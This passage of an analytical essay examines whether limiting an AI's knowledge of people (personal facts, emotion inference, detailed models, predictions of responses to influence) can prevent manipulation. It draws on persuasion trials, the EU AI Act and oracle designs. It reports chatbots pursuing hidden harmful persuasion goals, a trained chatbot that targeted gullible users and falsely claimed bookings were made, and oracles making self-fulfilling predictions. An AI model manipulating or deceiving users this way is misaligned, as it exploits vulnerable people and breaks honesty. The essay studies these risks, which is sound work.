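*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a trial that varied all three kinds of knowledge. In it, 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers used personal facts in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with these details and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. In a third version, a separate model used all this information to choose among possible replies.

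Without personal facts, a conversation moved opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal facts added 0.43 points, and none of the three methods ever added more than 1. Other changes usually mattered more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal facts about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
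| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o rather than a written message from it | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o rather than an older one | 3.50 |

These figures come from comparisons with different starting points, so small gaps between them mean little. The two rows on choosing replies show the effect of a trained skill. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In the open models, this skill, learned largely from other people's reactions, added about five times as much as personal facts did. In the commercial models, it added only slightly more than personal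 facts.

When the newer version of GPT-4o followed an instruction to argue with facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. An AI can therefore mislead people without any special knowledge of them, by flooding them with claims about a subject.

This trial is strong evidence that knowing a person's politics and demographics adds little to an argument about policy. It is weaker evidence about Ana, because her age and party are almost no help in predicting when she is likely to bet. Another reason is that Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, while Ana acts against an opinion she already holds.

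The label "non-personalised" doesn't fully fit the ordinary conversations, because they lasted seven turns on average and the chatbot read everything the participant wrote. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages. Some of that advantage may have come from adapting to the person, although a conversation also leaves room for more arguments. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of a profile to a chatbot that can already talk to its target. A chatbot that knew nothing about the person might do considerably worse.

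Smaller studies have mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one experiment but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponents, out-persuaded humans in about two thirds of trials. Because this compares an AI with people, it doesn't by itself show how much the facts contributed. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found stronger effects in a simulation when a model used characteristics such as religious belief than when it used only a person's previous answer.

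The answer is uncertain partly because few researchers had tested the question directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised the messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites successes for tailored messages, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

### Predicting who will change their mind

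A manipulator who could predict how each person would respond could choose the best approach for each. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Their dataset, PUPPET, covers everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some conversations drew on a profile of the participant, and others were generic. In most conversations, the chatbot also had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. A harmful goal might be to convince the participant that investing more money is generally a good idea, even at high risk. Harmful goals doubled the odds that a participant's belief would move in the harmful direction.

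Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript and the participant's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. The best result accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how much people's beliefs changed. Adding a profile with the participant's personality, demographics, moral values and life goals made little difference for three of the models; GPT-4o's correlation, for example, went from 0.460 to 0.453. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424.

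This suggests that a general profile is a poor guide to whether someone will give in. But the models already had what the participant said during the conversation, which may have made much of the profile redundant. A manipulator's task is also different, because it has to choose which message to send. A personal fact could help with that choice even if it doesn't improve predictions from a finished transcript. The fact that Ana bets when she is lonely is also far more specific than an extraversion score.

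### An AI without personal facts

The next table shows which kinds of knowledge each study varied. No study removed general facts from a model. At most, the researchers told a model to use tactics it probably already knew.

| Study | Personal facts | General facts | Trained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Differed between simulated users | Not varied | Compared before and after training |
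| Sabour and colleagues | Same kind for every agent | List of strategies added | Not varied |
| De Freitas and colleagues (experiments) | Not used in the farewell | Stock appeal or neutral goodbye | Not varied |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not varied | Instructions to use tactics added | Not varied |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Added in three ways | Eight persuasion strategies compared | Added by training on earlier conversations |
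| Shen and colleagues | Profile added to conversations and to predictions | Tactics added together with a hidden goal | Not varied |

An AI denied only personal facts could still do a good deal of manipulation with its general facts and trained skill. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, for example, caused people to make extra mistakes without any information about the particular person, and Li and Yin altered people's decisions with a model of how participants in general responded. Withholding personal facts would help most against manipulation that exploits rare weaknesses, takes a lot of effort, or tends to backfire when aimed at the wrong person.

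Suppose a betting company has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 are in Ana's position on a given night. A free bet costs the company $5. Those 500 customers will each go on to lose $50, and the others will take the free bet and stop. If the company sends the offer to everyone, it spends $50,000 and takes in $25,000, so it won't make the offer. If it knows whom to target, it spends $2,500 and makes a $22,500 profit. In this case, withholding personal facts protects Ana. But if the company can tempt the same people with a message that costs nothing to send, it can send it to everyone at half past eleven every night, and Ana will get it whenever she is lonely.

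Carla is in a similar position, because a funeral seller who tells every customer that the price goes up tomorrow doesn't need to know which of them are grieving most. Ben would gain more from the restriction if his reaction to criticism were unusual, because a rival who guessed wrong might give another student the frank comments they wanted.

Keeping personal facts from an AI that talks to people is also difficult. Ana may tell a chatbot that she can't sleep and that her sister isn't answering the phone. Erasing its memory afterwards would stop it from building a record of her, but it could still use what she said during the conversation. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study identified its targets from what it read in a single conversation, although it had first learned what to look for from many other conversations.

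Withholding personal facts would also limit helpful systems. Wu and colleagues found that giving chatbots a profile of the user raised their safety scores considerably, though partly because of how the answers were scored. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a profile raised persuasiveness by about 5%. These measures can't be compared directly, but they give some reason to fear that withholding personal facts would weaken help more than manipulation. Developers would have to change the model itself to remove general facts or trained skill as well, and would first have to decide what general knowledge about people to allow.

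## Limits by subject matter and by level of detail

The simplest way to decide what an AI may know about people is to list forbidden subjects, such as their emotions or their debts. A developer could also allow every subject but limit how much detail the AI may learn about any one person. The European Union has put a list into law, so people have some experience of how one works. The idea of limiting detail comes from an online discussion, and nobody seems to have built a system that follows it.

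### The European Union's list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a small number of practices. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits selling or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system aims to distort someone's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

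Only the ban on inferring emotions limits what an organization may use a system to learn about people. A bank can know that a customer is 82 or deep in debt without breaking Article 5(1)(b), which concerns what the bank does with that fact. But an employer who uses cameras to find out which employees are unhappy breaks Article 5(1)(f), even if the employer only wants to make them happier.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained both bans in its February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

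Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern what a system knows about people's minds.

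The amendment also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that infer emotions from people's faces or voices outside work and education. A betting company that read Ana's mood through her webcam would not have to meet those rules until December 2027.

### People the list leaves out

The ban on exploitation does not cover Ana's loneliness. The European Commission interprets a "specific" social or economic situation as membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. It excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. It also excludes "grievances", which may be a slip for "grief". Even if it isn't, Carla's grief would be excluded for the same reason. Excluding a weakness because anyone can have it is odd if the aim is to prevent manipulation, since companies can exploit such a weakness in anyone.

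The Commission accepts that some temporary circumstances count, including over-indebtedness. If Ana lost so much money that she could not pay her debts, an offer that exploited her desperation might be illegal. That protection would start only after the betting had done much of its damage. Even then, the company would have to be exploiting a vulnerability caused by her debts, and a free bet timed for a lonely night might not qualify.

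Ben would have had a better chance under an earlier draft. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the ban to cover "known or predicted personality traits", which could plausibly include a tendency to give up after criticism. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a paper from that year, objected that the amendments mentioned personality traits six times without defining them. The final law omits them. A list that covers most exploitable traits needs some vague entries, and companies cannot easily tell whether they are complying with those.

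Article 7 of the Act uses a more open idea of vulnerability. It lists factors for the Commission to consider when it adds systems to the high-risk category. One factor is whether people are in a vulnerable position in relation to someone else because of an imbalance of power, which may come from knowledge, age, economic circumstances or other sources (Oxford University Press blog, 2024). This is close to Goodin's relational view, and it could cover Ana and her bookmaker. It suits officials who are deciding what to regulate, but it would be hard to use in a ban with heavy fines.

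Ana and Carla may still have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One of the European Commission's examples of manipulation is a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. A funeral seller who waited until Carla was crying would be doing much the same. But Article 5(1)(a) covers the technique and its effects without mentioning personal traits, so any protection it gives Carla does not come from the list of traits.

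### The exception for medicine and safety

The ban on inferring emotions covers only work and education because employers and schools have so much power over employees and students. The European Commission also cites doubts about whether the technology works, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, but it acknowledges benefits in medicine and safety.

For example, an employer may not use AI to measure employees' anxiety from signs of stress. The Commission makes an exception if the stress would pose a specific danger, as it might for someone handling dangerous chemicals. A system could detect the same emotion in the same person by the same method in both situations, but in the laboratory it might prevent an accident. Even then, the employer may not use the data for other purposes, such as judging the employee's performance.

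The exception is too narrow to cover some helpful systems. The Commission states that AI designed to detect burnout or depression at work or in education remains illegal. Some people who did not realise they were depressed would have welcomed a warning. The ban may still be right, because an employer who knew which employees were depressed could quietly stop promoting them.

The ban on exploitation has no such exception, but the Commission interprets it to similar effect. A bank may consider a customer's age or poverty if its system is designed to protect and support people in that position.

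Article 5(1)(f) is also limited to inferences from biometric data, which means measurements of a person's body or movements, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. If Ben's university requires him to use a writing assistant, the assistant may infer from what he writes that he is discouraged, but not from his typing rhythm. A chatbot that works from text can therefore learn a lot about students' emotions without breaking the ban.

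### Lopez's limit on detail

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the bans on manipulation and exploitation as ways to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. In an online discussion of AI alignment, Adele Lopez proposed a different way to protect that autonomy, arguing that an AI's model of a person can be too detailed, whatever subject it covers.

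In Lopez's example, simply asking someone to do something is fine, but using a complete model of their mind to find the words that would make them do exactly what you want crosses an important line. People normally protect themselves by choosing how much contact to have with others. This may not work with a very capable AI, which could infer a great deal from a few ordinary conversations. It might even learn enough from a few people to predict almost everyone else.

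Lopez therefore suggests restricting an AI to a simple model of people, perhaps one that covers only the physical conditions they need to stay healthy. Lopez recognised that such an AI would basically be a behaviorist genie. The AI could use richer models for specified purposes, such as a detailed model of someone's mind to find the cause of their depression, but it would have to return to the simple model for everything else, including any planning. Lopez was not sure this example would work. The scheme also requires engineers to locate an AI's models of people and get an honest account of what they contain.

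One reply gives a good reason to think less detail would make an AI safer. Suppose you ask an AI with a complete model of your brain to do something for you. It might work out that the most reliable way to satisfy you is to stimulate certain neurons, and start designing electrodes to do that. An AI with a weak model could not think of this, so it would be more likely to do what you asked. But the argument works only when cheating takes more knowledge of people than doing the job properly. Cheating was easy for the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which falsely told users that their flights were booked.

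Another commenter questioned whether people need privacy from a benevolent AI. People in villages and forager societies know much more about each other than people in cities do, and the commenter suspected that modern privacy isolates people. Someone replied that many people leave villages to escape being known so well, though their neighbours may have been judgmental in a way that an AI need not be. Whether it is bad to be known is a reasonable dispute, but it has little bearing on manipulation, where the worry is that the AI may not be benevolent.

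Another reply contrasted tricking someone with helping a person who asks a doctor or an AI how to beat an addiction. Both may require a detailed understanding of the person, but the addict asked for help, and a limit on detail would apply whether or not the person had asked.

### How much detail is too much

Lopez does not propose a way to measure detail. One option is to count bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. By this measure, exploitation may need very little detail. Once a betting company has learned that Ana bets when she is lonely, it needs at most one bit each evening to tell whether she is lonely. Her assistant can use the same bit, but it also needs to know whether she regrets her bets the next morning, how much she wants to save, and whether she and her sister are on speaking terms. A limit of one bit per evening would not hinder the company, but it would leave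 the assistant with too little information.

Limiting detail would weaken some kinds of manipulation. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built was much less effective when trained on a cruder account of how people learn. But Li and Yin changed people's decisions with a model that was right only 65% of the time, and De Freitas and colleagues kept people talking with one stock sentence. A limit strict enough to prevent all of this would leave a helpful system very little to work with.

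The restriction on planning also has a problem, because what the AI discovers with its detailed model is useless unless it reaches the part that plans how to help. Suppose an AI uses that model to discover that a man is depressed because he has seen almost nobody since his divorce. Engineers could allow the model to pass the planner only one entry from a list of 16 common causes, which is at most 4 bits. The planner would then receive isolation as the cause, but nothing about the divorce. Lopez fears that an AI could find the exact words that would get him to do anything, and this limit would make those words much harder to find. But a badly designed planner could still exploit his loneliness.

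### Ana, Ben and Carla under both limits

The table shows how two simple rules apply to the three cases. One forbids an AI from inferring emotions, and the other forbids it from building a detailed model of any individual.

| Person | No inferring emotions: wrongly forbids | No inferring emotions: wrongly permits | No detailed models: wrongly forbids | No detailed models: wrongly permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
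| Ana | Noticing that she is lonely and suggesting that she ring her sister | A free bet sent at the hour when she usually bets | Learning which evenings are hardest for her | A free bet sent to every customer late at night |
| Ben | Noticing that he is discouraged and starting with a strength | Hiding problems because he returns more often after praise | Remembering how he took comments on earlier drafts | Flattering every student |
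| Carla | Noticing that she is upset and suggesting that she decide tomorrow | Using her search history to guess the most she will pay | Learning what kind of funeral she would be glad of later | Showing every customer the most expensive coffin first |

Ana's case shows how a company could get around a list. A record of when she bets contains no information about emotions, but the company can use it to find the same evenings. A designer could forbid betting records too, but her sleep, her phone use and her sister's holidays also provide some information about her evenings. The European Commission faced this problem with poverty. It considers it exploitation, for example, when a lender targets people in low-income postcodes. But it does not apply the ban to companies that target people by the model of their phone or the size of their city, because these are too weakly related to the groups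 on the list.

Lists do have the advantage that outsiders can check compliance with them. An inspector can find out whether a supermarket has software that reads its employees' faces, but it is hard to see how one could establish that a company's model of Ana was slightly too detailed.

### Personal traits in ordinary text

Neither rule helps unless developers can control what a model infers about people. This is difficult because ordinary writing reveals a lot about the writer. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess attributes such as age, income and location. About 85% of the time, GPT-4's first guess matched the judgement of people who had studied the same profiles. A careful reader can make such guesses too, but would need far more time and could not do it for millions of users.

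An AI may not need much skill for this, since the simple classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* did it from wording alone. A developer who deleted every explicit mention of a user's traits would still leave much of the evidence. Similarly, the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study still learned to target gameable users when the background information no longer mentioned gullibility.

A developer could train a model never to state such inferences. This would be easy to test, but the model could still use them. A chatbot that never mentions Ana's loneliness might still choose different words on nights when she is lonely.

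### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can try to prevent a model from acquiring unwanted knowledge by removing it from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with hacking knowledge in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyberattack material from two phases of training but kept the model's general coding ability.

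The restrictions had a modest effect. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

The filter may have missed some relevant material. A model that understands software well may also be able to work out how to break it. If so, the comparison is discouraging, because a model that understands people well might likewise work out how to exploit them.

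Filtering has worked better on specialised facts. The model in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, never learned certain facts about biological weapons, but it could still use them when someone supplied them in a conversation. This weakness matters more for knowledge of people, because Ana supplies the relevant fact whenever she says she is lonely, whereas most users will never give a chatbot instructions for making a pathogen.

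Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model without training it again from the beginning, but the knowledge may only be hidden. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used existing methods to make models forget a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the rest. Those facts could not be worked out from the ones used in retraining, so much of the supposedly forgotten information must still have been in the models.

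European law now recognises some of these methods. The new bans on sexual images apply to systems that can readily produce them and lack adequate safeguards. William Fry notes that the examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Removing sexual images from training data is relatively straightforward because people can recognise them. Texts that teach a model to exploit grief are much harder to identify. A model trained on a novel about a widow and a dishonest undertaker might learn both what the widow wanted and how the undertaker cheated her.

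### Rebuilding a skill after its removal

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even if developers removed an AI's ability to manipulate people, a sufficiently general AI would rebuild it. He imagines an AI made of separate modules, in which engineers switch off the module for manipulating people. The AI would still need a general ability to teach itself new skills, because its designers cannot anticipate every task it might face, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. Since manipulating people helps with almost any goal, including earning money, the AI would use this general ability to learn manipulation from scratch. Byrnes does not see how engineers could prevent this.

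He compares the AI to some autistic people. He thinks they learn to understand others through general reasoning, much as they would learn to fix a car engine, while most people rely partly on social instincts. He calls this comparison controversial, and the argument does not depend on it.

Byrnes also considers keeping an AI unaware that people exist. He expects information about people to leak in, and he does not know what important task such an AI could do. He thinks working on an AI's motivations is more promising.

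His argument applies best to an AI that keeps learning and can see how people react to it. A chatbot can adapt during a conversation after its training ends, but it has little opportunity to build up a new skill over months unless its developer keeps training it on users' reactions. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study learned to pick out gameable users through this kind of training. The study did not directly test Byrnes's claim, because nobody had first removed the chatbot's knowledge of manipulation, but it shows that feedback can teach a model to manipulate without anyone intending it.

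The success of *Deep Ignorance* is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because a model can learn which messages get people to place a bet by chatting with the public, but it cannot learn how to make a pathogen that way. To keep an AI ignorant of people's weaknesses, a developer would therefore have to stop training it on people's reactions, but the AI also learns from those reactions which answers people find helpful.

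## Recognising stated ends versus predicting responses to influence

People also tell an AI what they want, so it can learn their goals without studying their reactions. This suggests a criterion based on what a system predicts, regardless of the subject or how detailed its model is. A *stated end* is a goal that a person has expressed in words, such as Ana's wish to save money. A *prediction under influence* is a forecast of what a person will do if given a particular message, offer or setting, such as a free bet at half past eleven. Under this criterion, an AI may recognise stated ends but may not make predictions under influence.

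There is a good case for drawing the line between recognising people's stated ends and predicting their responses to influence. This rule forbids the models that Dezfouli and colleagues, and Li and Yin, used to steer people. It also covers a betting company's table of test results, which a ban on inferring emotions would miss. It still lets the AI keep the evidence that people chose to give it.

### Two probabilities

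The criterion lets an AI estimate P(end | statement), the probability that a person has a certain end given what they have said. Suppose that half the people in Ana's position would rather save and half would rather gamble, and that 90% of the savers and 30% of the gamblers say they want to save. If Ana says it, the probability that she is a saver is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. (The 90% and 30% are assumptions about how words relate to values, and behaviour alone cannot supply them.)

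The criterion forbids an AI to estimate P(act | do(message)), the probability that a person does something if the AI sends them a message. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished observing that something has happened from intervening to make it happen. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes three levels of questions: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom tells us about a disease, doing covers whether an aspirin will cure my headache, and imagining covers whether it was the aspirin that cured yesterday's headache.

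The next table shows 100 of Ana's nights. A betting company tries to send its offers when she is lonely.

| Ana's mood | Offer | Nights | Nights on which she bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Yes | 16 | 12 |
| Lonely | No | 4 | 3 |
| Calm | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Calm | No | 70 | 7 |

Ana bets on three quarters of lonely nights and a tenth of calm nights, whether or not she gets an offer. The offers still appear to work very well, because she bets on 13 of the 26 nights with an offer (50%) and 10 of the 74 nights without one (about 14%). If nothing else affects both the offers and the betting, she would bet on 23% of nights whether she got an offer every night or never, so P(bet | do(offer)) is 23%, while P(bet | offer) is 50%.

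Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observational data alone almost always leave questions about the effects of interventions unanswered. This suggests that an AI with only such data could observe people for years without learning how to steer them. But someone who also knows how the data arose can often answer these questions, as we did by separating lonely nights from calm ones. A chatbot also chooses its own messages, usually based on text it still has, so its logs are close to a record of experiments.

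### What text reveals about responses

People also write about what influences them. If Ana tells her assistant that she always gives in to free bets, she is describing how she behaves. Language models have been trained on millions of remarks like this.

According to the economist Steve Bickley, a 2026 study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its predictions of which messages would have more effect correlated strongly with the real results, although the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 could also help to identify the social media posts most likely to put people off vaccination. These are predictions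 of how people respond to influence, though most of the responses were answers to survey questions.

Evidence that a model can imitate people's answers is less worrying. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that the simulations achieved 85% fidelity on survey questions. That figure mostly reflects what people say when nobody is trying to change their minds. Realistic answers don't establish that a model can predict the effect of an intervention, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) points out.

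Developers have some control over this ability. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On experiments it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before the training. Leaving out such data would make a model worse at predicting responses, but the GPT-4 results suggest it would still be fairly good.

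### Three versions of the criterion

The criterion could forbid more or less:

- The *behaviour ban* forbids predicting anything people do.
- The *influence ban* forbids predicting what people do under anyone's influence.
- The *own-output ban* forbids predicting how people respond to the AI's own outputs.

Suppose Ben usually works on Sunday evenings, his tutor is about to send him harsh comments, and his assistant is preparing comments too. Under the behaviour ban, the assistant can't predict anything Ben will do. Under the influence ban, it can predict that he will open his draft on Sunday, but not that he will close it after reading the tutor's comments. The own-output ban allows both predictions and forbids only predicting what Ben will do after reading the assistant's comments.

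The influence ban turns into the behaviour ban unless someone decides which influences count, because other people's words, offers and rules affect nearly everything people do. For example, Ben may work on Sundays because his university set a deadline for Monday, and a deadline is a form of influence.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a way to train an AI that cannot gain from the effects of its own answers. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. If it earns a reward for every accurate prediction, it has a reason to choose predictions that make themselves come true. Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this as follows:

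1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity *F*, such as how much Ana will bet tonight, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. Occasionally, a machine hides the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure event*. An automated system waits to see what happens and gives the oracle a score *S*(*F*, *o*) for accuracy.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

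The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the machine erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula, such as −(*F* − *o*)², whose average is highest when *o* is the expected value of *F*. Only erased answers are scored, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the published prediction is 6, the company makes 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published answers would do best to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction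 is perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it raises the profit by 75%. Scoring published forecasts can also reward dishonesty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that even when exactly one forecast would match the forecaster's beliefs once published, a different one may get the best expected score.

The counterfactual oracle is similar to the own-output ban, but it removes only the incentive to influence people, not the knowledge of how to do it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, so it could know exactly how Ana would respond to each possible answer.

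The design also limits what people can ask. If they want to know whether a treatment works, somebody has to give it whenever the machine erases the answer, or there will be no result to score the answer against.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" once someone reads it. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Because investors will read the answer too, either 10% or 90% would become correct if the oracle gave it as the answer, so the oracle's choice between them would determine the startup's chance of success.

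Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule determines in advance, so the oracle has no choice in what it reports. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, this set is the range from what would happen without an answer to a value that would come true once announced. For the fictional company, it would run from 6 to 10.5. But to calculate the range, the oracle must be able to estimate what would happen after each answer it might give, and the own-output ban forbids that knowledge.

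### Understanding a sentence

To recognise a stated end, an AI must understand what the person means, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that what a speaker means depends on their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to treat her intention as part of his reason for believing it.

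People also mean things they don't literally say. If a driver mentions that she is low on petrol and her passenger replies that there is a station round the corner, he implies that it is open. Grice called this a *conversational implicature*. People often state their ends this way. Ana might write "I can't have another month like this one" without mentioning money. To find the stated end, her assistant has to work out why she would say that, which requires a model of her mind.

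This objection defeats the behaviour ban, because writing is behaviour and language models learn by predicting what people write. The influence ban has nearly the same problem, because each message in a conversation is a response to the one before. The own-output ban lets the assistant interpret Ana's message but makes replying difficult. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains that speakers tacitly expect their listeners to be able to work out what they mean. That expectation is a prediction about the effect of one's own words.

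The best reply is to distinguish predicting what Ana will understand from predicting what she will do. Most sentences have a standard meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes theories that explain communication through social norms or the functions of expressions instead of speakers' intentions. The assistant can expect Ana to understand "the bank opens at nine" without predicting whether she will go there. A ban on predicting how she will act on the assistant's own output, but not how she will understand it, is coherent but leaves a gap. The assistant could still predict that Ana will take "your friends are playing tonight" as a hint that she is missing out, and the message works because she understands that hint.

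### Teaching, warning and comforting

A good teacher thinks about how a comment will affect the student. Ben's assistant begins by naming a strength because it expects him to give up otherwise. All three bans forbid that prediction.

The problem gets worse if the assistant is to teach him over a whole term. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which reliably achieves many different goals with several steps must contain a predictive model of its environment. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result. By asking the agent to pursue different goals and watching what it does, an observer can recover *P* with an error of at most

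√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. For an AI tutor, the environment includes Ben and the actions are comments on his work. The model that the theorem requires would therefore contain predictions of how Ben responds to the tutor's own outputs.

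The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, whose rules never change, and in which every situation can be reached from every other. Ben fits these assumptions poorly, since he improves with practice and can't unread a comment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, which is closer to teaching. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if it is optimised only for the immediate result of its next action. A tutor that answers one question at a time might therefore comply with the own-output ban.

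A defender of the bans can reply that Ben could tell the assistant how to treat him. If he asks it to always start with a strength, it can do so without predicting anything. This works for people who know how they react and are willing to admit it. But his request also gives the assistant the fact about him that a rival would want.

Warnings are easier to reconcile with the own-output ban, because the counterfactual oracle is well suited to them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about risks want predictions that will prove false, because they intend to prevent what it predicts. A counterfactual oracle might forecast that Ana will lose $200 tonight if nobody reads the forecast. Ana reads it and goes to bed instead. The oracle could supply the warning's content, but it could not predict which wording would make her listen.

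Comforting someone is harder, because its whole purpose is to affect them. An assistant could offer Carla sentences that people generally find kind, but it couldn't work out that a remark about "a better place" would upset her.

### Protecting Ana from advertisements

To protect Ana from betting advertisements, an assistant has to know which ones tempt her. The behaviour ban and the influence ban both forbid that knowledge, but the own-output ban allows it because the advertisements come from someone other than the assistant.

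Supporters of the stricter bans can reply that the assistant should block every betting advertisement, which requires only Ana's stated end and the ability to recognise an advertisement. This is a good policy if the offers make her bet. But in the example of the 100 nights, the offers had no effect, so she would still bet on 23 of those nights with the advertisements blocked. A call to her sister might help more, but the assistant can't discover that if it isn't allowed to predict what influences her.

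The own-output ban has a different problem. If the assistant can predict that Ana will accept a free bet from a bookmaker, it can easily guess that she would accept one that the assistant relayed, because both predictions rest on the same fact about her.

### Ends that are mistaken, adapted or produced by influence

The criterion also relies on people's stated ends being a good guide to what they want or what is good for them. Sometimes people are wrong, as when Ben asks for help with his grammar but the problem is his argument. An assistant can correct such mistakes by pointing them out, and none of the bans prevents that.

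Other stated ends reflect what a person has learned to do without. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed in this way *adaptive*. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, but if satisfying preferences is all that matters, he loses nothing by going without them.

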